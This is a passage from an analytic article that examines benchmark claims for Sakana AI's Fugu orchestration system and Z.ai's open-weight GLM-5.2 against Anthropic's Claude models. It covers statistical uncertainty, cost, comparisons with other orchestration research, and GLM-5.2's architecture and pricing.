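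The chart's figures for Humanity's Last Exam are also lower than Anthropic's. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Japan's Sakana AI Unveils Fugu, Claims Edge Over Claude Fable 5*, the chart covers only the text questions, and all the models in it scored between 44.3% and 53.3%. The top score is probably Fable 5's, since *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis measured that model at 53% on this exam, even though it refused 9% of the questions. The table above instead compares two scores on the full exam, Sakana AI's for Fugu Ultra and the 56.8% that Anthropic had published for Mythos Preview.

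Sakana AI used the higher Claude score but left out Mythos 5, whose scores were in the same system card. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, 88.0% on Terminal-Bench, 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 88.9% on CharXiv. If Sakana AI had included it, Fugu Ultra would have trailed by 2.3 points on CharXiv instead of leading narrowly.

Fable 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench because its safeguards triggered during 20.9% of its attempts, which Opus 4.8 then finished.

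### The two-question lead on GPQA Diamond

Fugu Ultra's 95.5% on GPQA Diamond is about 189 correct answers out of 198. Mythos Preview's 94.6% is about 187.

With 198 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points for Fugu Ultra and 1.6 for Mythos Preview. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.5² + 1.6²), or about 2.2 points, more than twice the 0.9-point lead. Two equally good systems would score at least 0.9 points apart about two-thirds of the time.

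Even a question-by-question comparison, which usually narrows the uncertainty, could not show that Fugu Ultra's lead was more than chance. In the best case for Fugu Ultra, it answered every question that Mythos Preview answered, plus two more. If the systems were equally good, each of those two questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and both would favour the same system half the time.

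Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated and plans to stop reporting it. The top scores are close together. Mythos 5, a newer model that is stronger on most tests, scored 94.1%, half a point below Mythos Preview. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worker that Fugu relied on most for these questions, scored 94.3% by itself.

Mythos Preview is a more useful comparison here than the public Fable 5, because at launch Anthropic had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

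### The larger lead on LiveCodeBench

Fugu Ultra leads Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench by 3.4 points, or about 36 of the 1,055 problems. The standard error is about 0.8 points for Fugu Ultra's score, 0.9 for Fable 5's and 1.2 for the gap between them. The lead is nearly three times its standard error, and two equally good systems would differ by this much only about once in 200 comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of problems.

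The calculation assumes, though, that both systems were tested under the same conditions. Sakana AI ran Fugu with EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, and found a defect that made correct solutions crash if they read their input in a particular way. Sakana AI sensibly fixed the defect, but the fix could only help the systems that Sakana AI tested. If Vals AI's software had the same defect, Fable 5 lost points for correct programs. If it didn't, the fix only removed a disadvantage that Fugu would have had.

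The age of the problems is another reason for caution. They date from May 2023 to April 2025, so all of them were more than a year old when Fugu came out. Sakana AI says the benchmarks were new to Fugu, but this covers only Fugu's own training, and other companies trained the workers that wrote most of the answers. Contamination may have raised Fable 5's score as well, so it doesn't explain the gap by itself, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how either system would handle a new problem.

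### CharXiv and CTI-REALM

The lead on CharXiv Reasoning is 0.4 points. Sakana AI also ran Opus 4.8 on this benchmark, so its measurements can be checked against Anthropic's. Sakana AI scored the model at 84.2%, while Anthropic reports 80.5% without tools and 89.9% with them. Part of the difference may come from Sakana AI's use of OpenAI's older GPT-4o as the judge.

Whatever the cause, two companies measured the same model and got results at least 3.7 points apart, so a 0.4-point lead between systems measured by different companies is too small to mean anything. Sakana AI also doesn't state in its appendix whether Fugu's workers had tools for this test. Mythos Preview scored 86.2% without tools and 92.5% with them, so Fugu Ultra is level with it if the workers had no tools and well behind if they did.

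CTI-REALM is the only security benchmark in the chart, and the Mythos models are known for security. This would be the most interesting of Fugu Ultra's wins if Sakana AI had described how it ran the test, but the appendix on test conditions doesn't cover CTI-REALM. Sakana AI's later *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports 72.1% on the benchmark for a version of Fugu built for security work, and is more restrained, describing that version's results as "comparable to" those of Mythos Preview.

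### Where the Claude models lead

The two largest gaps in the table both favour Anthropic. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 leads Fugu Ultra by 6.3 points and the older Mythos Preview leads it by 4.1. Sakana AI gave Fugu up to 1,000 turns per task, in effect no limit, and got consistent results when it repeated the test with a second harness. The turn limit and the choice of harness are therefore unlikely to explain the shortfall.

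On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap is 6.8 points. That is nearly five times its standard error, which is about 1.4 points for 2,500 questions if the runs are independent. Differences in grading could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

Fugu Ultra can use Opus 4.8, but not Fable 5 or Mythos Preview. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and Fable 5 scored 80.0%, and Fugu Ultra closed 4.5 points of that 10.8-point gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% and Mythos Preview scored 56.8%, and Fugu Ultra closed 0.2 points of that 7-point gap.

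The scores on Terminal-Bench are much closer. Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points, or two tasks out of 89, and with so few tasks each score alone has a standard error of about 4 points. Neither Anthropic's figure nor the lower one that Sakana AI seems to have used is enough to show which system is better at this work.

### Fugu Ultra against its own workers

Comparing Fugu Ultra with its workers shows whether the orchestration adds anything. Sakana AI published exact scores for the three workers it names, at their maximum reasoning effort, on eleven benchmarks. The last column of this table shows where the best worker's score came from.

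| Benchmark | Fugu Ultra | Best named worker | Gain | Source of the worker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +4.7 | Vals AI |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | +4.5 | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | +3.9 | OpenAI or leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | +2.4 | Sakana AI |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) | +2.4 | Sakana AI |
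| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +1.2 | Google |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | +0.2 | Anthropic or Artificial Analysis |
| τ³ Banking | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) | 0.0 | Leaderboard |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −0.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) | −1.0 | Artificial Analysis |
| MRCR v2 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | −1.2 | OpenAI |

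Four of these benchmarks are not in the earlier table. LiveCodeBench Pro has harder programming problems, τ³ Banking simulates conversations with a bank's customers, and the other two test how well a model finds and uses information in very long texts.

Fugu Ultra beat the best worker on seven benchmarks, tied on one and fell short on three, with an average gain of about 1.5 points. That is respectable because the best worker changes from benchmark to benchmark, and no single worker would do as well across all of them.

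The largest gains are in coding. Sakana AI describes those on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench as "in the range of 5-6%" and compares them to the step from one model generation to the next. These are percentages of the worker's score, and in percentage points, the unit of the table, the gains are 4.5 and 3.9. The Terminal-Bench gain depends on the harness, since Anthropic's system card lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Opus 4.8 at 82.7% in other harnesses, both slightly above Fugu Ultra.

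Sakana AI did its own measurement of the best worker in only two rows, and the gain was 2.4 points in both. Two benchmarks are too few to prove that outside scores inflate the other gains, but 2.4 points is the better-supported estimate of what orchestration adds on tests of this kind.

Orchestration can also go wrong. The basic Fugu, which picks one worker at a time, scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, ten points below Opus 4.8 and almost level with GPT-5.5. If Opus had performed as well in Sakana AI's harness as in Anthropic's, Fugu could have gained about ten points by choosing it every time. Planning several steps evidently helped Fugu Ultra a great deal on this benchmark.

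### The AutoResearch experiment

Sakana AI also ran its own experiments, which compared Fugu Ultra with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. The experiments did not include Mythos or Fable. Sakana AI calls the three rivals Models A, B and C and changes their order between experiments, so readers can't tell which is which.

The most carefully reported of these uses AutoResearch, a setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model, runs the training, and keeps each change that improves the trained model. The measure is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. A model that predicts the text more accurately needs fewer bits.

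Each agent ran 123 experiments on one Nvidia H100 chip, which took about 14 hours. Sakana AI repeated this three times per agent with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

| Agent | Mean result (± standard deviation) | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu Ultra | 0.9774 ± 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 ± 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 ± 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
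| Model A | 0.9822 ± 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Fugu Ultra came first, but its mean is 0.0007 better than Model C's, a difference of less than 0.1%. With three runs each, the standard error of that gap is √((0.0019² + 0.0011²) / 3), or about 0.0013. The gap is roughly half the standard error, so a fourth run could easily have reversed the order. Fugu Ultra's lead over Model A is 0.0048, which is more than three standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance.

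Sakana AI acknowledges that the gains are modest and says Fugu Ultra improves "both peak performance and consistency". Fugu Ultra did have the best single run, but its results varied more than those of Models A and C, though less than Model B's. The equal budget covers only the training runs on the chip. Fugu Ultra can consult several models before each change, and Sakana AI doesn't report how much more text Fugu Ultra generated than its rivals.

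Some of the other experiments produced wider margins. In one, each system wrote a program to work out the reading order of classical Japanese letters, whose characters lie scattered across the page. Measured against an expert's reading of 25 pages, Fugu Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1 and the best rival's scored 0.642. In another, each system had one attempt at writing a program to solve a Rubik's cube. Fugu Ultra's program and one rival's solved all 300 test cubes, averaging 19.72 and 19.76 moves between the two programs, while the other two rivals' programs crashed. One attempt per system is too few to estimate reliably how often such crashes would happen.

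### "Shoulder-to-shoulder" and "exceed"

Sakana AI's launch post describes Fugu Ultra as "shoulder-to-shoulder" with the Claude models. That loosely fits the closest results, including GPQA Diamond, CharXiv and Terminal-Bench, where the gaps are too small to separate the systems, but it doesn't fit SWE-Bench Pro or Humanity's Last Exam. Across the six benchmarks with exact scores for both sides, Fugu Ultra averages about 1.8 points below the higher Claude score.

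A caption in the technical report contains the stronger claim that the Fugu models "exceed the capabilities of the Mythos Preview and Fable 5 model class". The caption belongs to a passage on scientific reasoning that names only one benchmark, GPQA Diamond. A two-question lead on that benchmark can't support a claim about a whole class of models, especially when Fable 5 leads on SciCode, another science benchmark. LiveCodeBench would have been better evidence, though only for competitive programming.

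Sakana AI later released Fugu Ultra v1.1, which uses newer workers and scored up to 7.9 points higher than the launch version. The company said the upgrade was "now beating" models like Fable 5 in complex coding and reasoning, and highlighted its gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ProgramBench. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic published no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the model's security safeguards block the task.

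## What others found when they tried Fugu

Sakana AI measured Fugu's launch scores itself, and no independent group seems to have evaluated it systematically since. The outside evidence is mostly accounts from individual users, many of which Sakana AI selected. Researchers have more carefully tested other ways of coordinating models, which gives some idea of how much coordination improves performance and what it costs.

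### Users' reports

Sakana AI had close to 500 early users before the June launch and published favourable comments from a few of them. A software engineer found Fugu Ultra significantly better than GPT-5.5 at reviewing code, saying that Fugu raised more than twenty issues where other tools flagged about three. On its product page, Sakana AI also quotes a researcher who used Fugu to survey about 20 papers and several patents in a few hours, a job that normally took three or four days. An executive rated the raw quality of Fugu's output as "on par with top frontier models".

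Sakana AI doesn't name these users, and a few chosen quotes can't show what the other testers thought. The code review comment also leaves out how many of the twenty issues were real. If seventeen were false alarms, the tool found no more bugs than one that reported only three real issues.

In a less flattering trial, a single prompt to build a game used up a five-hour usage quota, and the result was worse than the game GPT-5.5 built. One prompt is weak evidence about quality, since a second attempt could have turned out differently. The quota use is more informative because it suggests how much processing one request can trigger. How much that matters depends on the plan. Sakana AI's subscriptions cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, and the two larger ones allow 10 and 20 times the usage of the smallest.

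### What a request costs

Customers can also pay by the token. For the basic Fugu, they currently pay the standard rate of the top-tier model in the pool, however many models take part. Fixed rates will replace this on 5 January 2027. The table gives Sakana AI's prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output | Input and output above 272,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu, from 5 January 2027 | 5 | 25 | 7 and 35 |
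| Fugu Ultra v2 | 5 | 30 | 10 and 45 |
| Fugu Max | 2 | 6 | No increase |

Sakana AI promises never to charge the combined fees of the separate models. But the total cost also depends on the number of tokens, and orchestration increases that number. Each step of a Fugu Ultra plan is a separate call to a worker, which may have to read the question and the earlier workers' output before writing. A worker that uses tools needs another call after each result.

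If a question is 10,000 tokens long and a model writes a 5,000-token reply, one call at Fugu Ultra's rates costs $0.05 for the input and $0.15 for the output, or $0.20. If three workers each write 5,000 tokens, and each reads the question and everything written before, they read 45,000 tokens and write 15,000 in total. That costs about $0.68, or 3.4 times as much. Either the customer pays for that processing through a higher token count, or Sakana AI pays for it out of its margin. Sakana AI reports the tokens and cost of every request, so customers can measure this on their own work.

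### Comparing at equal cost

If an orchestrator uses three times as much processing as a single model, a fair test lets the single model use three times its usual amount. The model could reason for longer, or make several attempts and choose one, but it must choose without seeing the correct answer. Counting a success whenever any attempt is right, as pass@k does, would overstate the single model's performance, because real users have no answer key for picking the right attempt.

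Sakana AI compared Fugu with its worker models running at their maximum reasoning effort. This is a demanding comparison, but it does not ensure that both sides use the same amount of computation, and other research suggests that this matters. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela that gave single models and several multi-agent systems the same limit on reasoning tokens. The single models did as well or better on questions that require linking several facts.

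Leins and colleagues let each method use as many tokens as it needed, then compared the gains with the cost. They tested five open-weight models on 200 tasks in each of three fields. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answer up to twice. In best-of-three, it answers three times and selects one answer. In debate, two copies of the model answer, read each other's work and revise, and a judge writes the final version. The researchers tuned the prompts for all three methods under the same maximum budget, so that no method benefited from extra tuning. The scores are percentages averaged over the five models.

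| Field | One call | Self-Refine | Best-of-three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 61.6 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 63.7 |
| Chess puzzles | 29.5 | 30.7 | 33.0 | 31.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 89.1 |

Self-Refine used about twice as many tokens as a single call with a tuned prompt, and the other two methods used roughly three to four times as many. The count gives output tokens four times the weight of input tokens because output tokens cost more. Debate, the most elaborate method, did not significantly beat the tuned single call in any field. Harder tasks didn't benefit more. The results depended heavily on the model. Best-of-three raised GLM 4.7 Flash's programming score by 18 points, while debate lowered its mathematics score by 9.5 points.

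Every call in this study went to the same model, so the study doesn't measure the benefit of choosing among different models, which is Fugu's main selling point. Still, best-of-three scored 1.2 to 4.1 points higher than a single call. Fugu Ultra's average gain over its best named worker was about 1.5 points, or 2.4 on the two benchmarks where Sakana AI itself tested the worker. The benchmarks and models differ, but asking one model three times and letting it choose an answer can clearly produce gains of this size. A test of Fugu should include that alternative.

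### Coordination without training

Sakana AI trained Fugu to coordinate, but a short prompt can also turn an ordinary model into a manager. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *GVS5H*, using the same model with a fresh context for every role. The manager writes a plan and assigns one task at a time, and workers save notes and code in shared files for the next worker to read. The system can go through ten rounds.

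The researchers tried Fugu on the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, with five runs per model. Costs are for one run through all 100 problems at list prices.

| Model | One call, % | With manager, % | Cost, one call | Cost with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | 92.4 | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4 | 81.2 | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8 | 88.0 | $3.41 | $11.71 |
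| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2 | 93.0 | $2.73 | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4 | 92.0 | $3.46 | $15.43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4 | – | $61.11 | – |

All five models improved, and the cost roughly tripled on average. Three of them outscored Fable 5, but their leads of 1.6 to 2.6 points could easily be due to chance on 100 problems. Fable 5 also worked without a manager. More strikingly, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored about as well as Fable 5 for 9% of the cost.

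Part of the improvement came from things other than coordination. On 73 of the problems, the system ran the program on sample tests and reported the failures to the manager, help that the single call didn't get. Qwen3.8-27B also reached its output limit in 150 of its 500 single calls, and 35 calls produced no code. Leaving out those 35 raises its single-call score only to 71.8%, so they explain little of its gain. In an earlier version without the sample tests, Opus 5's score rose from 88% to 95%, though in only one run. Some other models gained nothing or got worse.

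Gao and colleagues did not compare the two approaches with equal numbers of tokens, but their prices allow a rough comparison at similar cost. Luna with a manager matched a single call to Terra for less than half the cost. But a single call to DeepSeek scored as well as Terra with a manager for less than a third of the cost. A customer may therefore gain as much from finding a better cheap model as from adding a manager to an expensive one.

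The experiment shows that large gains are possible without training like Sakana AI's. It did not include Fugu, so it could not measure how much that training adds to a well-written prompt.

### OpenRouter's Fusion

OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, including Fugu, launched a simpler commercial rival called Fusion in the same month that Fugu appeared. Fusion sends a question simultaneously to a panel of models, which users can choose, each with access to web search. A judge model then lists where the answers agree, where they contradict each other and what they miss, and another model call uses this analysis to write the final answer. Fusion follows the same steps every time, whereas Fugu Ultra designs a new workflow for each problem.

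OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a benchmark of difficult research questions from the search company Perplexity. Data Science Dojo's *OpenRouter Fusion API* reports that, working alone, GPT-5.5 scored 60.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 58.8%, while a panel of cheaper models reached 64.7%. The best published combination, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 writing the answer, scored 69.0%, according to vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026).

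The most useful result for judging Fugu is that Opus 4.8 combined with itself scored 65.5%, a gain of 6.7 points without another company's model. Much of Fusion's benefit may therefore come from repeated attempts and careful synthesis. The combination that scored 69.0% includes Fable 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, so the extra 3.5 points may not come from combining different models.

None of these are equal-cost comparisons. Fusion charges for every model on the panel plus the judge, as Visualize Value's *How to Set Up a Fusion Model* explains. This makes the extra spending easier to see than it is under Fugu's single rate.

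### Which model answered

Fugu's hidden routing is a drawback for customers as well as testers. vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, objects in general to hosted services that hide their routing. Its own version of Fusion shows the operator which models took part and records what happened, so a user who gets a wrong answer can find out whether the mistake came from one model or from the final synthesis.

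Companies can exclude models from the basic Fugu's pool, which answers part of the objection by letting them keep their data away from a particular supplier. They still won't know which of the remaining models wrote an answer, so they can't easily trace an error or explain why the same request gave a different result a week later. Fugu's bill doesn't show which model wrote an answer either, since the current rate depends on the pool.

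Fugu Max's pool is fixed, like Fugu Ultra's, although enterprise customers can ask for custom arrangements. Sakana AI doesn't yet offer any version of Fugu in the European Union or the rest of the European Economic Area, where it is still working to comply with data protection law.

### Fugu Ultra v2 and Fugu Max

On 11 September, Sakana AI released a new Fugu Ultra and a cheaper system, Fugu Max. The company's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) compares the new Ultra with rivals including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and reports that Ultra got the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks. One of the five is SWEFish, an internal benchmark based on Sakana AI's own coding work.

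The largest lead stated in the announcement is on Chartography, a test of reading charts and other visual data. Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3, against 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Opus 5. This lead of almost 19 points is far larger than any of the June gains, but the announcement doesn't describe the tools or harnesses, so it is hard to judge how much of the lead comes from orchestration. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Fugu Ultra v2 scored 74.3.

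Fable 5 was still absent from the pool, as were Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In its announcement, Sakana AI describes the pool as made up of "open and specialized models" but also refers to the frontier models that Fugu Ultra orchestrates. Fugu Ultra probably still calls some closed models, which Sakana AI doesn't list. The price is the same one that *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* gave for the launch version.

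Fugu Max has Sakana AI's largest pool of models, including many open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron family. Sakana AI reports that Fugu Max scored highest among similarly priced models on six benchmarks, again including SWEFish. It also says Fugu Max extended the Pareto frontier on seven of ten benchmarks, meaning that no single model in the comparison was both cheaper and better. Its output price is 40% to 60% lower than those of Anthropic's Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

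However, prices per token can be a poor guide to the cost of finished work. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B cost $2.55 per million output tokens and Terra cost $12. But Qwen produced about 27 times as much text in its single calls, so the same 100 problems cost $18.95 with Qwen and $3.41 with Terra.

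## What GLM-5.2 is and what Z.ai claimed for it

GLM-5.2 is a single model that anyone can download, so a tester can know which system produced a score, which isn't possible with Fugu's hidden routing. GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens of text and writes up to 128,000, but cannot read images. Z.ai built it on GLM-5, a model from February 2026, and designed it for coding jobs that take an AI agent hours.

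### How the model works

Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active per token. The listing for *GLM-5.2-FP8* gives 753 billion, which probably includes a small extra module that speeds up text generation.

So few parameters are active because GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Language models consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of the feed-forward networks with sets of smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router to each set. For every token, the layer does the following:

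1. The router reads the token's hidden state x and scores every expert.
2. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores and gives each a weight gᵢ.
3. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs: y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

If the router keeps two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's. The model doesn't run the other experts on that token. In GLM-5 the router chooses among 256 experts, according to Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026). This routing resembles how Fugu picks a worker, but it happens again for every token in every such layer, and the experts are parts of one network that Z.ai trained together.

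GLM-5.2 uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, so it needs roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model of 40 billion parameters. All of its experts must still be held in memory, because the next token may need any of them. The compressed FP8 version uses one byte per parameter and takes up about 744 gigabytes. An article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, says that GLM-5, which is the same size, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Most users will therefore pay a company to run GLM-5.2 for them, even though the download is free.

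### Attention over a million tokens

Attention is the main obstacle to long contexts. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of L tokens requires about L²/2 comparisons in every layer. Ten times as much text requires a hundred times as many comparisons, and a million tokens require about 500 billion per layer.

GLM-5 reduced this computation with a method from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. A small component called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token for relevance, and the full attention calculation covers only the highest-scoring ones. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the indexer keeps 2,048 tokens. For the last token of a million-token text, that is about 0.2% of the earlier tokens.

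The indexer still has to score every earlier token in every layer. Each score takes little compute, but the total becomes large in long texts. Bai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Z.ai found that neighbouring layers select 70% to 100% of the same tokens, so much of the scoring is redundant. They removed three-quarters of the indexers from a model with 30 billion parameters and had the other layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. The time to process a 200,000-token prompt fell from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds, and generation speed rose from 58 to 86 tokens per second, with negligible loss of quality. Keeping every fourth indexer without further training made the model noticeably worse, so the researchers either searched for the layers that most needed their own indexer or trained each remaining indexer to serve several layers.

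GLM-5.2 uses a modified form of this idea, called IndexShare, in which each group of four layers shares one indexer. Z.ai says IndexShare cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens of context.

The technical report *GLM-5* calls DeepSeek's method "lossless by construction", which seems too strong, because if the indexer misses a relevant token, that layer can't use it. In four tests with 128,000 tokens of context, the sparse version of GLM-5's base model matched or beat the ordinary version on three and scored 3.3 points lower on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents. The loss is small, but these tests used only about an eighth of GLM-5.2's maximum context.

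Z.ai wrote that a million-token context is "easy to claim, but much harder to keep reliable", according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Most of the launch scores don't test whether GLM-5.2 is reliable at that length. Where the model card gives a context limit for Z.ai's own coding runs, it is between 256,000 and 400,000 tokens. Only the three coding benchmarks that outside organisations ran used the full million.

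Z.ai also used speculative decoding to make the model generate text faster. A small draft module proposes several tokens at once, and the main model checks them together and keeps those it accepts. GLM-5.2 accepts an average of 5.47 tokens at a time, compared with 4.56 for its predecessor, GLM-5.1, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

### Training and the Huawei reports

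Z.ai trained GLM-5's base model on 28.5 trillion tokens, but it hasn't disclosed the data specific to GLM-5.2. It did explain why it stopped using GRPO, the algorithm used to train earlier GLM models and Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but GLM-5.2's training tasks ran so long that Z.ai split single attempts into pieces, which made such comparisons difficult. The company switched to proximal policy optimisation, in which a second model, the critic, evaluates each attempt individually.

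The training hardware is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reported that Z.ai trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B processors and no Nvidia chips. The article attributes the figure to Z.ai without naming a document, and its opening paragraph says only that Z.ai "purportedly" trained the model this way. If the report is true, it would be a notable failure of US policy, because Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025 and cannot buy Nvidia's best chips.

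Z.ai's technical report supports a narrower claim, that the company adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's, through work on low-level code and on inference software, which runs a finished model. BestHub's *GLM-5.2 Tops Code Arena Benchmarks and Goes Open Source*, a summary of a Chinese launch text, also refers to inference on Chinese chips. A company can train a model on one make of chip and run it on another, and some of the reports may have confused training with inference. The claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei hardware is best treated as unconfirmed.

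### Licence and price

The MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell GLM-5.2, and Z.ai emphasises that the licence has no regional limits. Buyers of a closed model depend on continued access, as Fable 5's customers learned four days before GLM-5.2's weights came out.

GLM-5.2 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens through Z.ai's own service. Opus 4.8 costs $5 and $25, and Fable 5 costs $10 and $50. Z.ai charges $0.26 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and stored, which lowers the cost of long coding sessions that resend the same files. Its coding subscriptions range from $12.60 to $112 a month.

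Opus 4.8's output tokens cost 5.7 times as much as GLM-5.2's, but GLM-5.2 uses a lot of tokens, and The Decoder describes it as one of the least efficient models in its class. Axios put its running cost at roughly half that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says it can be as little as a quarter. The saving is larger over Fable 5, which averaged $31 per task on one set of office tasks, compared with $2.40 for GLM-5.2.

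### The launch scores

This table gives most of the results from Z.ai's model card. It leaves out the other Chinese models, a test called CritPt and three of the mathematics tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions, no tools | 40.5 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The same, with tools | 54.7 | 57.9 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
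| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 99.2 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairs to real software | 62.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| NL2Repo | Building a whole code project | 48.9 | 69.7 | 50.7 | 33.4 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 58 | 70 | 10 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding compiled programs | 63.7 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 39.5 |
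| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line jobs, Terminus-2 harness | 81.0 | 85 | 84 | 74 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The same, "best reported harness" | 82.7 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
| FrontierSWE | Engineering projects lasting many hours | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 39.6 |
| PostTrainBench | Improving small models by further training | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 | 21.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long jobs, such as writing a compiler | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
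| MCP-Atlas | Use of software tools | 76.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 69.2 |
| Tool-Decathlon | Use of software tools | 48.2 | 59.9 | 55.6 | 48.8 |

GLM-5.2 is a clear improvement on GLM-5.1, which scored 58.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 63.5 (62.0 on the repository page) on Terminal-Bench with Terminus-2. Against Opus 4.8, it leads on three of the card's 19 rows, ties on one and trails on 15. One of those three is Terminal-Bench under "best reported harness", the row with the oddly low score for Opus. Against GPT-5.5, it leads on seven rows and trails on eleven. The claim in Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* that GLM-5.2 "consistently outperformed" GPT-5.5 is therefore wrong.

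The four-point gap between Opus and GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench amounts to three or four tasks out of 89, which could easily be chance. On SWE-Marathon, Opus scored twice as high as GLM-5.2. Z.ai ran GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Pro in the OpenHands harness with a custom prompt. Opus's score of 69.2 on that benchmark matches the one Anthropic published, so the two models probably weren't tested under the same conditions.

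According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai's release post summed up these results by describing the model's capability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" at similar token use. The claim concerns coding, and Z.ai supported it with a chart of coding performance against tokens used. In that chart, GLM-5.2's "max" setting used far more tokens than "high" for very little improvement. The model card has no column for Opus 4.7, but The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 beat that model on PostTrainBench and finished behind Opus 4.8.

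CAISI disagreed with Z.ai. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, but on CAISI's own private software engineering benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named.

CAISI also found that a short prompt from Z.ai had a surprisingly large effect on GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. Without the prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, the model scored 5% to 10% lower on CAISI's tests. Z.ai used the same prompt on AIME 2026, where GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.8 by only 3.5 points.

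### Where Mythos would have stood

Z.ai's launch comparisons included no Mythos or Fable model. According to The Decoder, this was because Anthropic had just withdrawn Fable 5 and had never released Mythos broadly. Z.ai could still have copied Anthropic's published scores, as Sakana AI did a week later.

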